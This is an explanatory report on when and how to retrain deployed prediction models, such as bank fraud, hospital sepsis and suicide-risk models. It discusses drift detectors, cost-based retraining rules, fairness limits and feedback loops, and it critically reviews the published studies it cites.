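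Operators therefore also monitor signals they can measure without knowing outcomes. The simplest way is to compare current inputs with those from the training period. To calculate the Population Stability Index (PSI), common in credit scoring, operators sort an input's values into bins. For each bin, they multiply the change in its share of cases by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then add up the results. They commonly treat a total above 0.2 as drift.

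Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 cases it did so on 29 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 or more on almost none. Much of this is due to chance, since random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 with ten bins and 50 cases. Staff at a small clinic could get a false alarm every day and soon learn to ignore the alarms.

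The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised false alarms on an average of less than half a day per simulated month. Its best result was detecting a large artificial shift in age on 90% of the affected days. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, raised equally few false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts, so a lack of alarms can mean that a detector is insensitive. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, which corrects for testing many inputs at once, greatly reduced false alarms. However, the detailed counts are identical with and without the correction, so they don't support that claim.

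The bank has the opposite problem. With 10,000 payments a day, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level detects a gap as small as about 1.4 percentage points, and many shifts of that size are real but harmless. Even a very large shift can be harmless. When Brom switched the language of the requests from Portuguese to English, accuracy on the automatic decisions changed by only 0.1 points.

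Some methods estimate performance from the model's own confidence. If a calibrated model is 90% confident on average, it should be right about 90% of the time. But if a new kind of fraud resembles ordinary shopping, the model can miss it without becoming less confident. *FMMO* (2026), which proposes a monitoring framework, lists this reliance on confidence scores instead of true labels as a key limitation. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between predictive models to detect failures while aiming to ignore harmless shifts. They report good results on standard benchmarks and hospital data.

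The most useful early signals may be specific to the business. Katz gives the example of a travel forecast that assumes customers make 60% of bookings at least 30 days before arrival. If that share falls to 40% because people start booking later, the forecast will be far too low, and the booking dates will show the change weeks before anyone travels.

A warning that isn't based on outcomes is more often a reason to investigate than to retrain. In Sadeghian and colleagues' scheme, an alert leads to retraining only if enough labels arrive while the detector still indicates drift.

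### The data feed

Engineers should compare recent records with records from the training period, looking at missing values, units, category codes and the number of rows. They should also trace a few cases by hand from the source system to the model. A drop in performance that begins on the day of a software release may have been caused by the release. At the Boston hospital that changed its diagnosis codes in 2015, counting the codes unknown to the model would have exposed the problem at once. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that hospitals have a team track changes in software, data standards, clinical guidelines and health policy, so that it can plan for them.

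The recorded outcomes need checking too. When researchers read patients' records at Vanderbilt, they confirmed only 58% of the suicide attempts coded under the ninth edition of the diagnosis codes, but more than 90% of those coded under the tenth (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021, *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*). A model's measured performance could therefore change when a hospital switches editions, even if the patients and the predictions stay the same.

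If the data feed is at fault, the remedy is to repair it, because retraining on the corrupted records could build the fault into the model.

### New people and new purposes

The Vanderbilt suicide-risk model shows how a change in use can look like degradation. Researchers trained the model on records from before 2017 to estimate a patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Its inputs included diagnoses, medication and past hospital visits. Walsh and colleagues then ran it on 77,973 patients who came for a hospital stay, emergency care or day surgery between June 2019 and April 2020. They did not show doctors the results.

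The probabilities from Walsh and colleagues' suicide-risk model were wrong at first. The researchers had expected this, because about a fifth of the people in the training sample had attempted suicide, far more than among ordinary patients. A simple recalibration on the first five months of outcomes corrected the probabilities for the next five. The model also ranked patients better in some settings than in others. For suicide attempts, the AUC was 0.84 in the adult hospital, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54, close to chance, in psychiatric care. The researchers concluded that the model needed recalibrating and updating before use in a new setting.

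Vanderbilt later put the model into use. When the hospital extended it to a broader population, the median number of flagged patients per true case (the number needed to screen) jumped from 19 to 136, so the share of flagged patients who had the outcome fell from about 5.3% to about 0.7%. Among the original kind of patients, the median was 22, so the share was still about 4.5%. Anyone looking only at the figure for the broader population would have concluded that the model had collapsed within a month.

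These medians also suggest how much the group had changed. If 4.5% of flagged patients from the original population had the outcome, but only 0.7% of all flagged patients did, the original population made up at most about a sixth of those flagged.

If suicidal behaviour is rarer in the broader population, a model that ranks the new patients just as well will still produce more false alarms for each true case. New training data can't make the outcome more common, so retraining was not the obvious remedy. The hospital could instead go back to the original population, set a higher threshold for the new patients, or accept the extra screening, which Davis, Walsh and Matheny thought might still be feasible. They advised examining performance in particular clinics and said Vanderbilt would retrain the model on more recent data. Retraining may well have been sensible for a model built on records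 from before 2017, but the jump in February 2021 was not evidence for it.

Sometimes the model also ranks the new people's risk poorly. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested a Vanderbilt model on patients unlike those it was trained on. The model's AUC for suicide attempts within 30 days was 0.69, about the same as the existing screening's 0.71, while a model from another research network reached 0.84. For these patients, switching to the other model looks more promising than adjusting a threshold.

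### Separate groups

An overall decline may come entirely from one group. In the Vanderbilt validation, the number needed to screen for a suicide attempt in the highest-risk band was 176 for Black patients and 373 for White patients, and 256 for men and 323 for women. The whole study recorded only 129 attempts, so these differences are uncertain.

The bank faces the same problem of small numbers. If a tenth of its frauds affect customers over 70, it sees about 35 such cases a week, and the standard error of their catch rate is 6.8 points. It would need ten weeks to measure this group as precisely as it measures all customers in one week. If it checks twenty groups at the usual 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm, so a bad result for one group needs to be confirmed on later data. Such a result can still speed up the search for a cause, because a loss confined to one clinic or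 one type of merchant suggests a local change in practice or in the data.

### A small model fitted to recent data

If none of these checks explains the fall, Katz recommends fitting a lightweight "shadow" model to a recent window of data and comparing it with the incumbent. The comparison should use later cases that neither model was trained on. If the shadow model does much better, conditions have changed and the incumbent is out of date. If both do badly, the problem may be in the features, the labels or the pipeline that delivers them.

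The small model may also perform worse than the incumbent simply because it is small. The bank can allow for this by fitting the same kind of model to data from before the decline. If the small model used to score five points below the incumbent and now matches it, the incumbent's relative performance has fallen. A short window of recent data follows the change more closely but may contain too few cases, as *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* notes. That project, on hospital patients with COVID-19, chose the most recent 2,000. With a 30-day label delay, even the newest usable data are a month old.

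*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a method that flags unusual payments on fraud data. The method's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 across four periods. The best retrained version scored 0.22 in the last period, so retraining on newer data recovered only a small part of the loss. The fraud rate also fell, from 3.49% to 3.13%, while the score was dropping fastest, and rarer fraud by itself makes a larger share of alarms false. More retraining on the same inputs would probably have helped little.

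Adding new inputs can improve a model's predictions. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* tested the Vanderbilt approach on emergency patients who already had suicidal thoughts. The AUC was only 0.645 at one hospital and 0.547 at another. Adding social and psychological details from doctors' notes raised it to 0.734 and 0.680.

When the small model clearly outperforms the old one, adjusting the old one may not be enough. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an anomaly detector for an industrial test plant whose configuration had changed. Recalibrating the detector on newer data kept its false-positive rate steady but did not preserve its ability to detect anomalies. An operator who monitored only false alarms would have thought recalibration had worked.

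A decline can also have more than one cause, so the operator should measure performance again after each repair. For each finding, the table gives a first remedy and the mistake an operator might be tempted to make.

| What the checks show | First remedy | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A fall within the range of chance | Keep the incumbent, gather more cases and set a date for the next decision | Retraining on noise |
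| Inputs have moved but no outcomes are in yet | Watch more closely and speed up the labels where possible | Retraining because of an input alarm alone |
| Missing values, unknown codes or a failed join | Repair the feed and score the affected cases again | Retraining on corrupted records |
| A change in how staff record outcomes | Correct the labels and measure again | Blaming the model for a change in record-keeping |
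| New people or a new purpose | Return to the tested use, or validate the model and set a threshold for the new one | Mistaking a rarer outcome for a worse model |
| A loss confined to one group | Look for a local cause and limit the model's use for that group if the harm is serious | Applying one correction to everybody |
| Sound ranking but wrong probabilities | Recalibrate | Trusting a steady AUC, or refitting the whole model |
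| A small recent model does much better | Retrain once there are enough outcomes from after the change | Recalibrating a model that ranks cases wrongly |
| The incumbent and the small model both do badly | Examine the features, labels and pipeline, and look for new inputs | Retraining repeatedly on the same inputs |

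## Deciding whether an update is worth its cost and risk

Even if the bank has established that its catch rate has fallen and that the data feed is sound, it still has to work out whether a new model would save more than it costs. A drift alarm can't settle that, because it can go off over a change too small to be worth fixing. As Katz points out, an alarm based on a control chart goes off when recent errors would be surprising if nothing had changed.

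### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a real shift has happened, U the cost of an update, and S the loss from leaving a stale model in service. An operator that retrains pays U whether or not anything has changed. An operator that waits pays S if there has been a shift and nothing otherwise, which comes to pS on average. Retraining is therefore cheaper on average when

p > U / S

Katz proposes retraining when the probability of a real shift exceeds the cost of a needless update divided by the cost of keeping a stale model. If an update costs a bank $20,000 and keeping a stale model would cost it $90,000, the threshold is 22%, so the bank should retrain even if it thinks there is a 70% chance that nothing has changed.

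Katz suggests expressing the costs of updating and of keeping a stale model in the same units, even if the numbers are rough. The cost of an update includes engineers' time, computing and an allowance for the risk of a bad release, which the operator can estimate from how often past releases went wrong. The cost of keeping a stale model is the daily loss multiplied by the number of days the operator expects the model to stay stale. In Katz's example, an update costs about $1,000 and a stale forecast loses $500 a day, so retraining saves money if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days.

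The rule holds only if an update costs the same whether or not there has been a shift, and if it removes the whole loss immediately. Katz acknowledges that retraining after a shift avoids most but not all of the loss, but the formula doesn't subtract the remainder. The article uses invented examples and reports no trials, so it gives a way to reason about the decision but no evidence that operators who use the rule do better.

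### The fraud example over 90 days

The bank is losing $1,000 a day. It could retrain the model for $20,000, which is less than the $60,000 update considered earlier. Retraining would take 10 days and restore 80% of the lost performance. If the decline lasts 90 days, waiting costs $90,000. Retraining costs $46,000: $20,000 for the work, $10,000 in losses during the 10 days it takes, and $16,000 in losses over the other 80 days, at $200 a day. If the decline ends on its own right away, the $20,000 would be wasted, because waiting would have cost nothing.

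If the decline lasts with probability p, retraining is cheaper on average when 20,000(1 − p) + 46,000p < 90,000p, or when p exceeds about 31%. This threshold is higher than the simple rule's 22% because an update can save only $64,000 of the $90,000 loss ($800 a day for 80 days), and $20,000 divided by $64,000 is about 31%. The simple rule still works if S is the loss that an update would prevent.

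The probability in this calculation also differs from the one in Katz's rule. A real shift can disappear before the new model is ready, and the bank then wastes its money just as it would after a false alarm. With these figures, retraining pays only if the decline lasts at least 35 days, rather than the 20 days found by dividing $20,000 by $1,000 a day.

The bank could also keep monitoring the model and retrain only if the decline persists. Suppose a week of data would be enough to tell. If labels arrive 30 days late, the bank would have to wait 37 days.

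| Choice | Cost if the decline lasts 90 days | Cost if it passes at once | Average cost at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait throughout | $90,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
| Retrain now | $46,000 | $20,000 | $33,000 |
| Watch for 7 days, then retrain if it persists | $51,600 | $0 | $25,800 |
| Watch for 37 days, then retrain if it persists | $75,600 | $0 | $37,800 |

If a week is enough, the bank should wait and monitor unless it is more than 78% sure that the decline will last. With the 30-day label delay, that threshold falls to about 40%, so a bank that is 50% sure should retrain now. The delay makes waiting for evidence much less attractive, but it also gives the retrained model fewer recent outcomes to learn from.

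So far we have assumed that the update works. If the decline has a 50% chance of lasting, retraining saves the bank $12,000 on average compared with waiting throughout. Suppose that a faulty release, for any of the reasons described in the next section, would cost an extra $100,000. Waiting is then cheaper on average if the probability of a faulty release exceeds 12%. A test that cut this probability from 12% to 4% would be worth up to $8,000 to the bank. Delaying the release by five days for the test would add $4,000 in losses if the decline lasts, or $2,000 on average, so the test would still be worthwhile.

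### Where the numbers come from

The bank has to estimate the probability of a lasting decline from its evidence and what it knew beforehand. Katz recommends assuming a higher probability of a shift around product launches, price changes and new policies, and demanding stronger evidence in quiet periods. Suppose that 10% of dips in a quiet month begin a lasting decline, and that the latest figures are four times as likely if the decline is lasting than if it is temporary. Bayes's rule turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, which is almost exactly the bank's threshold. In a month when a competitor has just closed and thousands of new customers have arrived, the starting probability might be 30%. The same figures would then raise it to about 63%, and the bank should retrain.

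Katz also suggests doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. If retraining costs $40,000, the bank's threshold rises from 31% to about 63%, and if it costs $10,000, the threshold falls to about 16%. Halving the daily loss raises the threshold by the same amount as doubling the retraining cost, and doubling the loss lowers it by the same amount as halving that cost. A bank that puts the chance of a lasting decline at 50% would change its decision if the update cost twice as much as it had estimated, so it should spend an afternoon improving that estimate before it debates drift detectors. A bank that puts the chance at 80% would retrain in all these cases and doesn't need a better estimate.

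Finally, Katz advises testing the chosen threshold on past disruptions and quiet periods, because a threshold that seems sensible can still trigger retraining every week or never trigger it.

### Planning a series of updates

The basic rule treats each update as a single decision, but an update made today affects whether another will be worthwhile next month. The full method behind the Cash App post appears in a 2025 conference paper by Florence Regol and colleagues, who choose among whole schedules. Time runs in periods, and at the start of each one the operator either retrains or keeps the latest model. The total cost over all periods is proportional to

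α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the model's error rates in each period)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If the bank counts only missed frauds, missing all 1,500 frauds in a month, at $200 each, would cost $300,000. A $20,000 retraining therefore gives an α of about 0.067. The update pays for itself once it has reduced the miss rate by 6.7 percentage points for a month, or by less for longer.

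To pick the best schedule, the bank would need to know how often future models will be wrong about future payments. Cash App's researchers estimate this by testing a handful of past models on the data from every later period. A simple regression then predicts the error rate from the date of the training data, the date of the test data, the gap between them and a summary of how much the data have shifted. The researchers use the uncertainty in this prediction to estimate the range of possible total costs from retraining and from keeping the model.

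They then compare the 95th percentile of each spread, the level that costs would stay below 95% of the time, and retrain if retraining has the lower one. This rule guards against bad outcomes and can give a different answer from comparing averages. If the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that the decline will last, waiting costs $18,000 on average and retraining costs $25,200, which favours waiting. But the 95th percentile is $90,000 for waiting and $46,000 for retraining, so the cautious rule favours retraining. If there is also a 10% chance of the $100,000 faulty release, the 95th percentile for retraining rises to $120,000 and the rule favours waiting. A cautious operator could therefore choose either option, depending on which bad outcomes the estimates include.

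The researchers compared their method with drift detectors and other rules on seven datasets. The table shows the results on one dataset, where models predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. The "ideal schedule" is the one an operator would choose with perfect knowledge of future error rates.

| Electricity data | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost at α = 0.1 | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost at α = 0.9 |
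|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| Cash App's method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| ADWIN detector, 5% setting | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |

With the same models and the same drift, the ideal schedule had five or six retrainings when retraining was cheap and none when it was expensive. The ADWIN detector retrained once on average in both cases, because drift detectors don't take costs into account. Cash App's method did better, but it still updated less than half as often as the ideal schedule when retraining was cheap.

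According to the paper's abstract, the method consistently beats existing ones on all seven datasets. In the detailed results, it had the lowest cost on six, and a rival rule did slightly better on flight delays. Some margins are also tiny. On restaurant reviews, for example, the method's cost was 0.1293 and the next best was 0.1294.

An operator may not know α accurately. On a dataset of video-game reviews, the researchers found that the total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far off, and that overestimating the cost of retraining did more harm than underestimating it. This is only mildly reassuring, because all the methods had similar costs on this dataset, so no mistake could have added much to the total. The bank's threshold, by contrast, doubled when the cost of retraining doubled.

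Cash App's researchers also give a quick test of whether to consider retraining at all. If L is the most that one extra period of data can change the error rate, the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. For example, suppose an operator decides monthly for a year whether to retrain, α is 0.5, and each additional month of data lowers the error rate by at most 0.4 percentage points (L = 0.004). The limit is about 0.8, which is less than one, so the operator shouldn't retrain that year. The test is useful mainly for slow drift. After an abrupt change, one month's data can change the error rate so much that L is too large for the limit to rule anything out.

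### Which errors to count

An overall error rate can include mistakes that hardly affect anyone who uses the model. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agency whose model predicts the price of every kind of home, although its customers ask only about mansions. If studio apartments change in price and mansions don't, the model's errors increase but the agency gains little from retraining.

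Their measure of staleness therefore weights errors by how much they resemble the cases the model is now receiving. For each new case, it multiplies the model's error on every recent example with a known outcome by that example's similarity to the new case, then averages the results. It adds up these averages over all the new cases and subtracts the same total calculated with the model's training data, so that only an increase counts. The operator decides how much error to treat as equivalent to retraining. In the paper's illustration, five seconds of training counts as 150 wrong answers.

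Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA) retrains a model when its staleness passes a threshold. A second version uses the total staleness since the last update, and a third retrains at a fixed interval. In each version, the operator chooses the setting that would have minimized cost on past data. They report that CARA came close to the ideal schedule on artificial data, and that on real data it was more accurate than drift detectors while retraining less often.

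If fraud simply becomes harder to predict, a measure that subtracts the old error will rise with the current model's errors, even though a new model might do no better. Cash App's researchers raise this objection, and also note that CARA can't adjust its threshold as new results come in. In their test on the electricity data with a low retraining cost, the threshold version retrained 0.33 times on average, compared with an ideal of 5.6, and its total cost of 2.73 was higher than the detector's. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, but their first objection still holds. The bank could address it by using the small recent model from the previous section to estimate how much a new model would gain.

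The choice of metric can matter even more than the choice of rule. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained a program to decide when to update a model that predicted late flights. The program made about 169 updates when they rewarded it for improvements in accuracy, but only about eight when they rewarded it for improvements in the F1 score, which depends on how well the model identifies late flights. However, the flight model was barely better than chance. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so calling every flight late would have given an F1 score of about 0.30, while the best score in this comparison was 0.23. The experiment shows that the metric can strongly affect the number of updates, but it gives little reason to prefer eight updates to 169.

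### Adding recalibration to the choices

Both CARA and Cash App's method offer a choice between retraining the model and keeping it. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, add a third option, recalibration, and assign it a cost of one unit, compared with five for retraining. They tested four policies on 1.35 million loans, about a fifth of which defaulted. They trained an initial model on loans issued before 2010, then applied each policy year by year to loans from 2010 to 2018.

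The selective policy does nothing when the inputs have changed little. After a moderate change, it recalibrates if the probabilities have become too inaccurate. After a large change, it retrains, and also recalibrates if either the ranking or the probabilities have become poor. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the average year-to-year change in calibration error.

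| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Selective policy | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The selective policy achieved more than half of the improvement in ranking that came from annual retraining, for about a quarter of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum conclude that well-chosen interventions can be better than frequent ones. Their evidence is weak. They picked the policy's thresholds after seeing how it performed over the same nine years, which no lender could do in advance. The uncertainty ranges for volatility overlap heavily, since there are only nine yearly results. The policy's reported cost of 12 units is also higher than the 7 that one retraining and two recalibrations should cost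 at the stated prices. It presumably includes the model's first training, which was either free under the other policies or counted as one of their yearly updates.

Low volatility is also a questionable goal, because a model that was equally bad every year would have no volatility. A version of the selective policy with one fewer recalibration had a lower average calibration error (0.026 against 0.032) and almost the same AUC. Rahman and Tabassum preferred the version with the extra recalibration because its performance changed less from year to year. A lender might have good reason to want steady performance, because a sudden change in scores can force it to get new approval limits signed off, but it would have to decide that steadiness was worth less accurate probabilities.

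A cheap partial remedy belongs in the calculation regardless of these results. At the same five-to-one ratio, recalibration would cost the bank $4,000. Suppose it took one day and recovered 20% of the loss, after allowing for the extra honest payments it stopped. Recalibrating would then be cheaper than either waiting throughout or retraining if the chance of a lasting decline were between about 22% and 35%.

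### A test of retraining, alerts and rollback together

Sadeghian and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a wider set of responses. Their policy can retrain the model, raise an alert or roll back to the old model. It retrains only when a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the outcomes in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has signalled drift but either of the other conditions isn't met, the policy raises an alert. A retrained model first handles a fifth of the traffic and then all of it, and the policy rolls back if the new model does worse than the old one.

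The researchers tried this policy on 13 streams of data. Eight were real public datasets on subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays, insects and forest types. They made the other five by adding drift or corrupted inputs to some of these. They compared the policy with six others, including never updating, retraining at fixed intervals, retraining whenever a detector signalled drift, and a version of the drift-detector policy that also accounted for cost. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the cost of its actions, and the cost of retraining was measured in errors. For the bank, a $20,000 update costs as much as 100 missed frauds at $200 each.

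Before the main runs, the researchers predicted that their policy would never be meaningfully worse than the simpler ones and would be much better when outcomes were scarce, retraining was expensive or inputs were corrupted. This prediction was wrong. When retraining once cost the same as one error, either fixed-interval or detector-triggered retraining had the highest score on every stream. The policy beat never updating, fixed-interval retraining and detector-triggered retraining all at once on four of the 13 streams, but only within limited ranges of cost.

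| Stream | Where the data came from | Cost of a retraining, in errors, at which the policy beat all three |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs followed by real drift | Electricity prices, altered | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest types | Real data | 146 to 1,706 |
| Gradual drift | Forest types, altered | 162 to 1,984 |
| Abrupt drift | Electricity prices, altered | 237 to 961 |

When an update cost less than the range, it was better to retrain more often, and when it cost more, it was better never to update. The four streams with such a range come from only two original datasets. Four other streams had no such range, and results on the remaining five varied too much between runs to establish one. The bank's figure of 100 errors falls inside only the first range. Sadeghian and colleagues had planned to study costs of 0.1 to 5 errors, far below all four ranges, and they acknowledge that they don't know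 whether realistic costs fall within them.

Some of the policy's losses came from its slow, cautious updates. When outcomes arrived 800 cases late, it needed about 6,400 cases to collect the labels, retrain and check the new model. On an insect dataset whose abrupt changes were at least 25,000 cases apart, it had time to finish, and it made about 2,800 more correct predictions than detector-triggered retraining. On a weather dataset altered to change about every 2,250 cases, it did slightly worse than never updating. A bank that needed 40 days to gather outcomes and retrain would have the same problem if fraudsters changed their methods every month.

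The policy also scored higher on 11 of the 13 streams when the researchers removed the check on each new model before full release, and with it the ability to roll back. This score counted each retraining as one error. The check had rejected or delayed many updates that would have helped. But in this experiment every error counted the same and retraining carried almost no penalty. It included nothing like the $100,000 faulty release, which is the kind of event such checks exist to prevent. The policy did avoid some unnecessary retraining. On the stream with abrupt drift, it retrained 60 times in 30 runs before the added change occurred, compared with 510 times for detector-triggered retraining.

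The cost-aware rival works much like the basic rule. After an alarm, it multiplies the accuracy the model has lost by the number of cases expected before the next alarm, and retrains if the result is at least the cost of retraining. When one retraining counted as much as one or ten errors, this rule beat the three-response policy on ten of the 13 streams. When one retraining counted as much as 1,000 errors, the rule nearly stopped retraining on the forest data, and accuracy fell to about 43%. The rule counted each loss only until the next alarm, but the losses continued for much longer. The bank would make the same mistake if it expected every decline to end within a month and so never found an update worth the money.

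How well an update policy works can depend heavily on the data. On the forest data, with a low retraining cost, never updating scored about 237,000, compared with about 401,000 for detector-triggered retraining. On a dataset of poker hands that had no drift, no policy did better than never updating, and fixed-interval retraining updated the model 379 times without improving accuracy. When the researchers varied the settings of their own policy one at a time, ten of the 21 changes helped on one group of streams and hurt on another. An operator therefore can't safely copy a policy or its settings from someone else's data.

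### Harms that resist pricing

Unlike the bank, which can refund a customer, a hospital can't undo a death from sepsis that its model failed to flag. Managers may also disagree about what a dollar value on unfair treatment would mean. Katz accepts that some organisations can't estimate the cost of a stale model because its effects are spread out or in dispute. In those cases, the calculation can show what each side must believe for its preferred choice to be right, but it can't resolve the disagreement.

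A team that declines to state a tradeoff may still be making one. The German hospital's threshold for sepsis alerts implied that about 36 false alarms were acceptable for each detected case. Staff who think that ratio is wrong can dispute it only because someone wrote it down.

A more serious problem is that the operator may count only its own costs. At Standard & Poor's, comparing only the firm's own costs and benefits would have favored keeping the old mortgage model, because investors stood to bear the losses. An assessment of the harm from keeping an outdated model has to include harm to customers, patients and others who have no part in the decision.

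Adding everything up can also hide who is harmed. Suppose a retrained fraud model raises the bank's overall catch rate from 70% to 78%, so it catches four more frauds a day. Among customers over 70, who suffer five frauds a day, the catch rate falls from 70% to 50%, so they lose one more payment a day. Overall, the new model is still better by $800 a day. None of the cost-based rules in this section would reject the new model, because none sets a separate condition for each group. Rahman and Tabassum state that they don't model fairness, and Sadeghian and colleagues warn that decisions based on overall figures can entrench unequal effects.

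The operator can instead set a fixed safety limit, rule out every option that breaks it, and then choose the cheapest of the rest. If the bank decides that no group's catch rate may fall by more than five percentage points, it can't release the new model to everyone, however much money that would save. It could keep the old model for customers over 70 or train a better candidate. A limit of this kind can also block a harmful delay.

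Performance limits can also rule out both waiting and retraining. A hospital might require its sepsis model to catch at least 80% of cases and find that it now catches 72%. Waiting breaks the limit, but so does using the old model for the ten days that retraining takes. The hospital needs a fallback for those days, such as extra checks by nurses, and the limit must apply to that fallback too. If the nurses alone would catch 60% of cases, switching off the model would mean missing more cases. When every available option breaks the limit, the hospital must compare harms again and choose the option that misses the fewest cases while it looks for a better one.

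A limit also has to allow for chance. A hospital that reacted whenever a model caught fewer than 80 of 100 sampled cases would often raise a false alarm about a sound model. If it instead accepted only a 5% risk of passing a model whose true catch rate is only 80%, the model would have to catch about 87 of the 100. The hospital has to decide in advance which mistake it would rather risk, and the more serious the harm, the more reason it has to demand proof that the model is safe.

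The limit must also measure the harm that matters. Sadeghian and colleagues require a new model to be at least as accurate as a program that always predicts the most common outcome. This is a sensible check to add to a comparison with the old model, since a badly degraded model is easy to beat. But it would be a poor limit for the bank. A program that approved all 10,000 daily payments would make 50 errors. A model that caught 40 of the 50 frauds and wrongly stopped 60 honest payments would make 70 errors and fail the test, even though it prevented $8,000 in fraud every day. The bank would do better to set one limit on missed fraud and another on honest payments stopped by mistake.

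## How retraining fails and the checks that catch it

When the bank considered retraining, it allowed for a faulty release that would cost $100,000. A release can go wrong in several ways, and one of the hardest to notice begins with a model that works. Many operators have no plan for catching such faults. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, suggests that models in clinical use often lack any updating strategy.

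### When a model's success spoils its training data

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 50% risk of septic shock for a group of patients and alerts their doctors. The doctors treat them early, and only 10% go into shock. The hospital's records now contain patients with dangerous symptoms and mostly good outcomes. A model retrained on those records will associate the symptoms with low risk, unless the data show that the patients escaped shock because of the alert.

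Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in 2023, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. In the first of three scenarios described in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a hospital acts on a model that predicts death and then retrains it. With its sensitivity held at 90%, the retrained model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, according to HealthDay (2023). To identify the same share of deaths, it had to flag more of the patients who survived.

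One model can also distort the data used to train another. When the simulated hospital had been using a model for acute kidney injury, a mortality model trained afterwards lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, presumably because preventing kidney injury also prevented some deaths. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that two models running at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

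The size of these losses must depend on how often the simulated doctors acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked, so a real hospital could see larger or smaller losses. The results are also not a reason to leave models alone. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, told Mount Sinai that such models need regular maintenance and that nobody should conclude they are unreliable.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when an operator retrains repeatedly in this way. Each new score estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the previous score. A higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the observed risk and therefore the next score.

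In an invented example, patients have a 50% risk of going into shock without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. Doctors give full treatment when the model's risk score is 50% and proportionally less when it is lower. Each retrained model's score is then 0.5 − 0.8 × the previous model's score. Successive models put the risk at 50%, 10%, 42%, 16% and 37%, and the scores eventually settle near 28%. At that point the predictions match the outcomes, so the model passes a calibration check. But patients get only 56% of the full treatment, and 28% of them go into shock, compared with 10% under full treatment.

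If doctors responded more sharply to the score, the predictions might never settle. Liley and colleagues prove that the predictions can end up alternating between two values, so that one model prompts treatment and the next discourages it. They also show that a better method of fitting models can perform worse in use, which might lead an operator to reject it. Their analysis assumes that the underlying risks stay the same and that each model is trained on only the latest period's data. Keeping older records in the training set would dampen the swings, though they may be out of date for other reasons.

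Feedback can also make a bad prediction come true. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a rule that denies a blood-oxygenating machine to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining on their deaths, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. Even if the machine has improved enough to save some of them, the hospital's data can't show it.

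An operator can't rely on accuracy to detect whether a deployed model is harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that stay accurate after deployment even though their use harms patients. It also finds that a fall in a model's ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign that the model is helping them.

The same problem occurs outside medicine. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommender system whose suggestions made a positive response more or less likely. The model was unbiased at first, but with repeated retraining its predictions drifted away from users' real interests. After about 10,000 steps, the error settled at about 0.2 in opposite directions for two groups of users. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use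 for some time, so a single clean test right after an update doesn't rule it out.

### Keeping some data clean

The simplest precaution is to record which predictions people saw and what they did in response. Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking the patients affected by predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. When fewer patients fall ill than the model predicted, the treatment may be working if clinicians nearly always followed the recommendations, but the predictions are probably too high if clinicians mostly ignored them.

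Treatment records alone don't remove the bias, because doctors choose whom to treat. Researchers can build models that estimate a patient's risk under each possible treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. Ideally they would use data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they must assume they have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and Balcarcel and colleagues caution that this may not be true.

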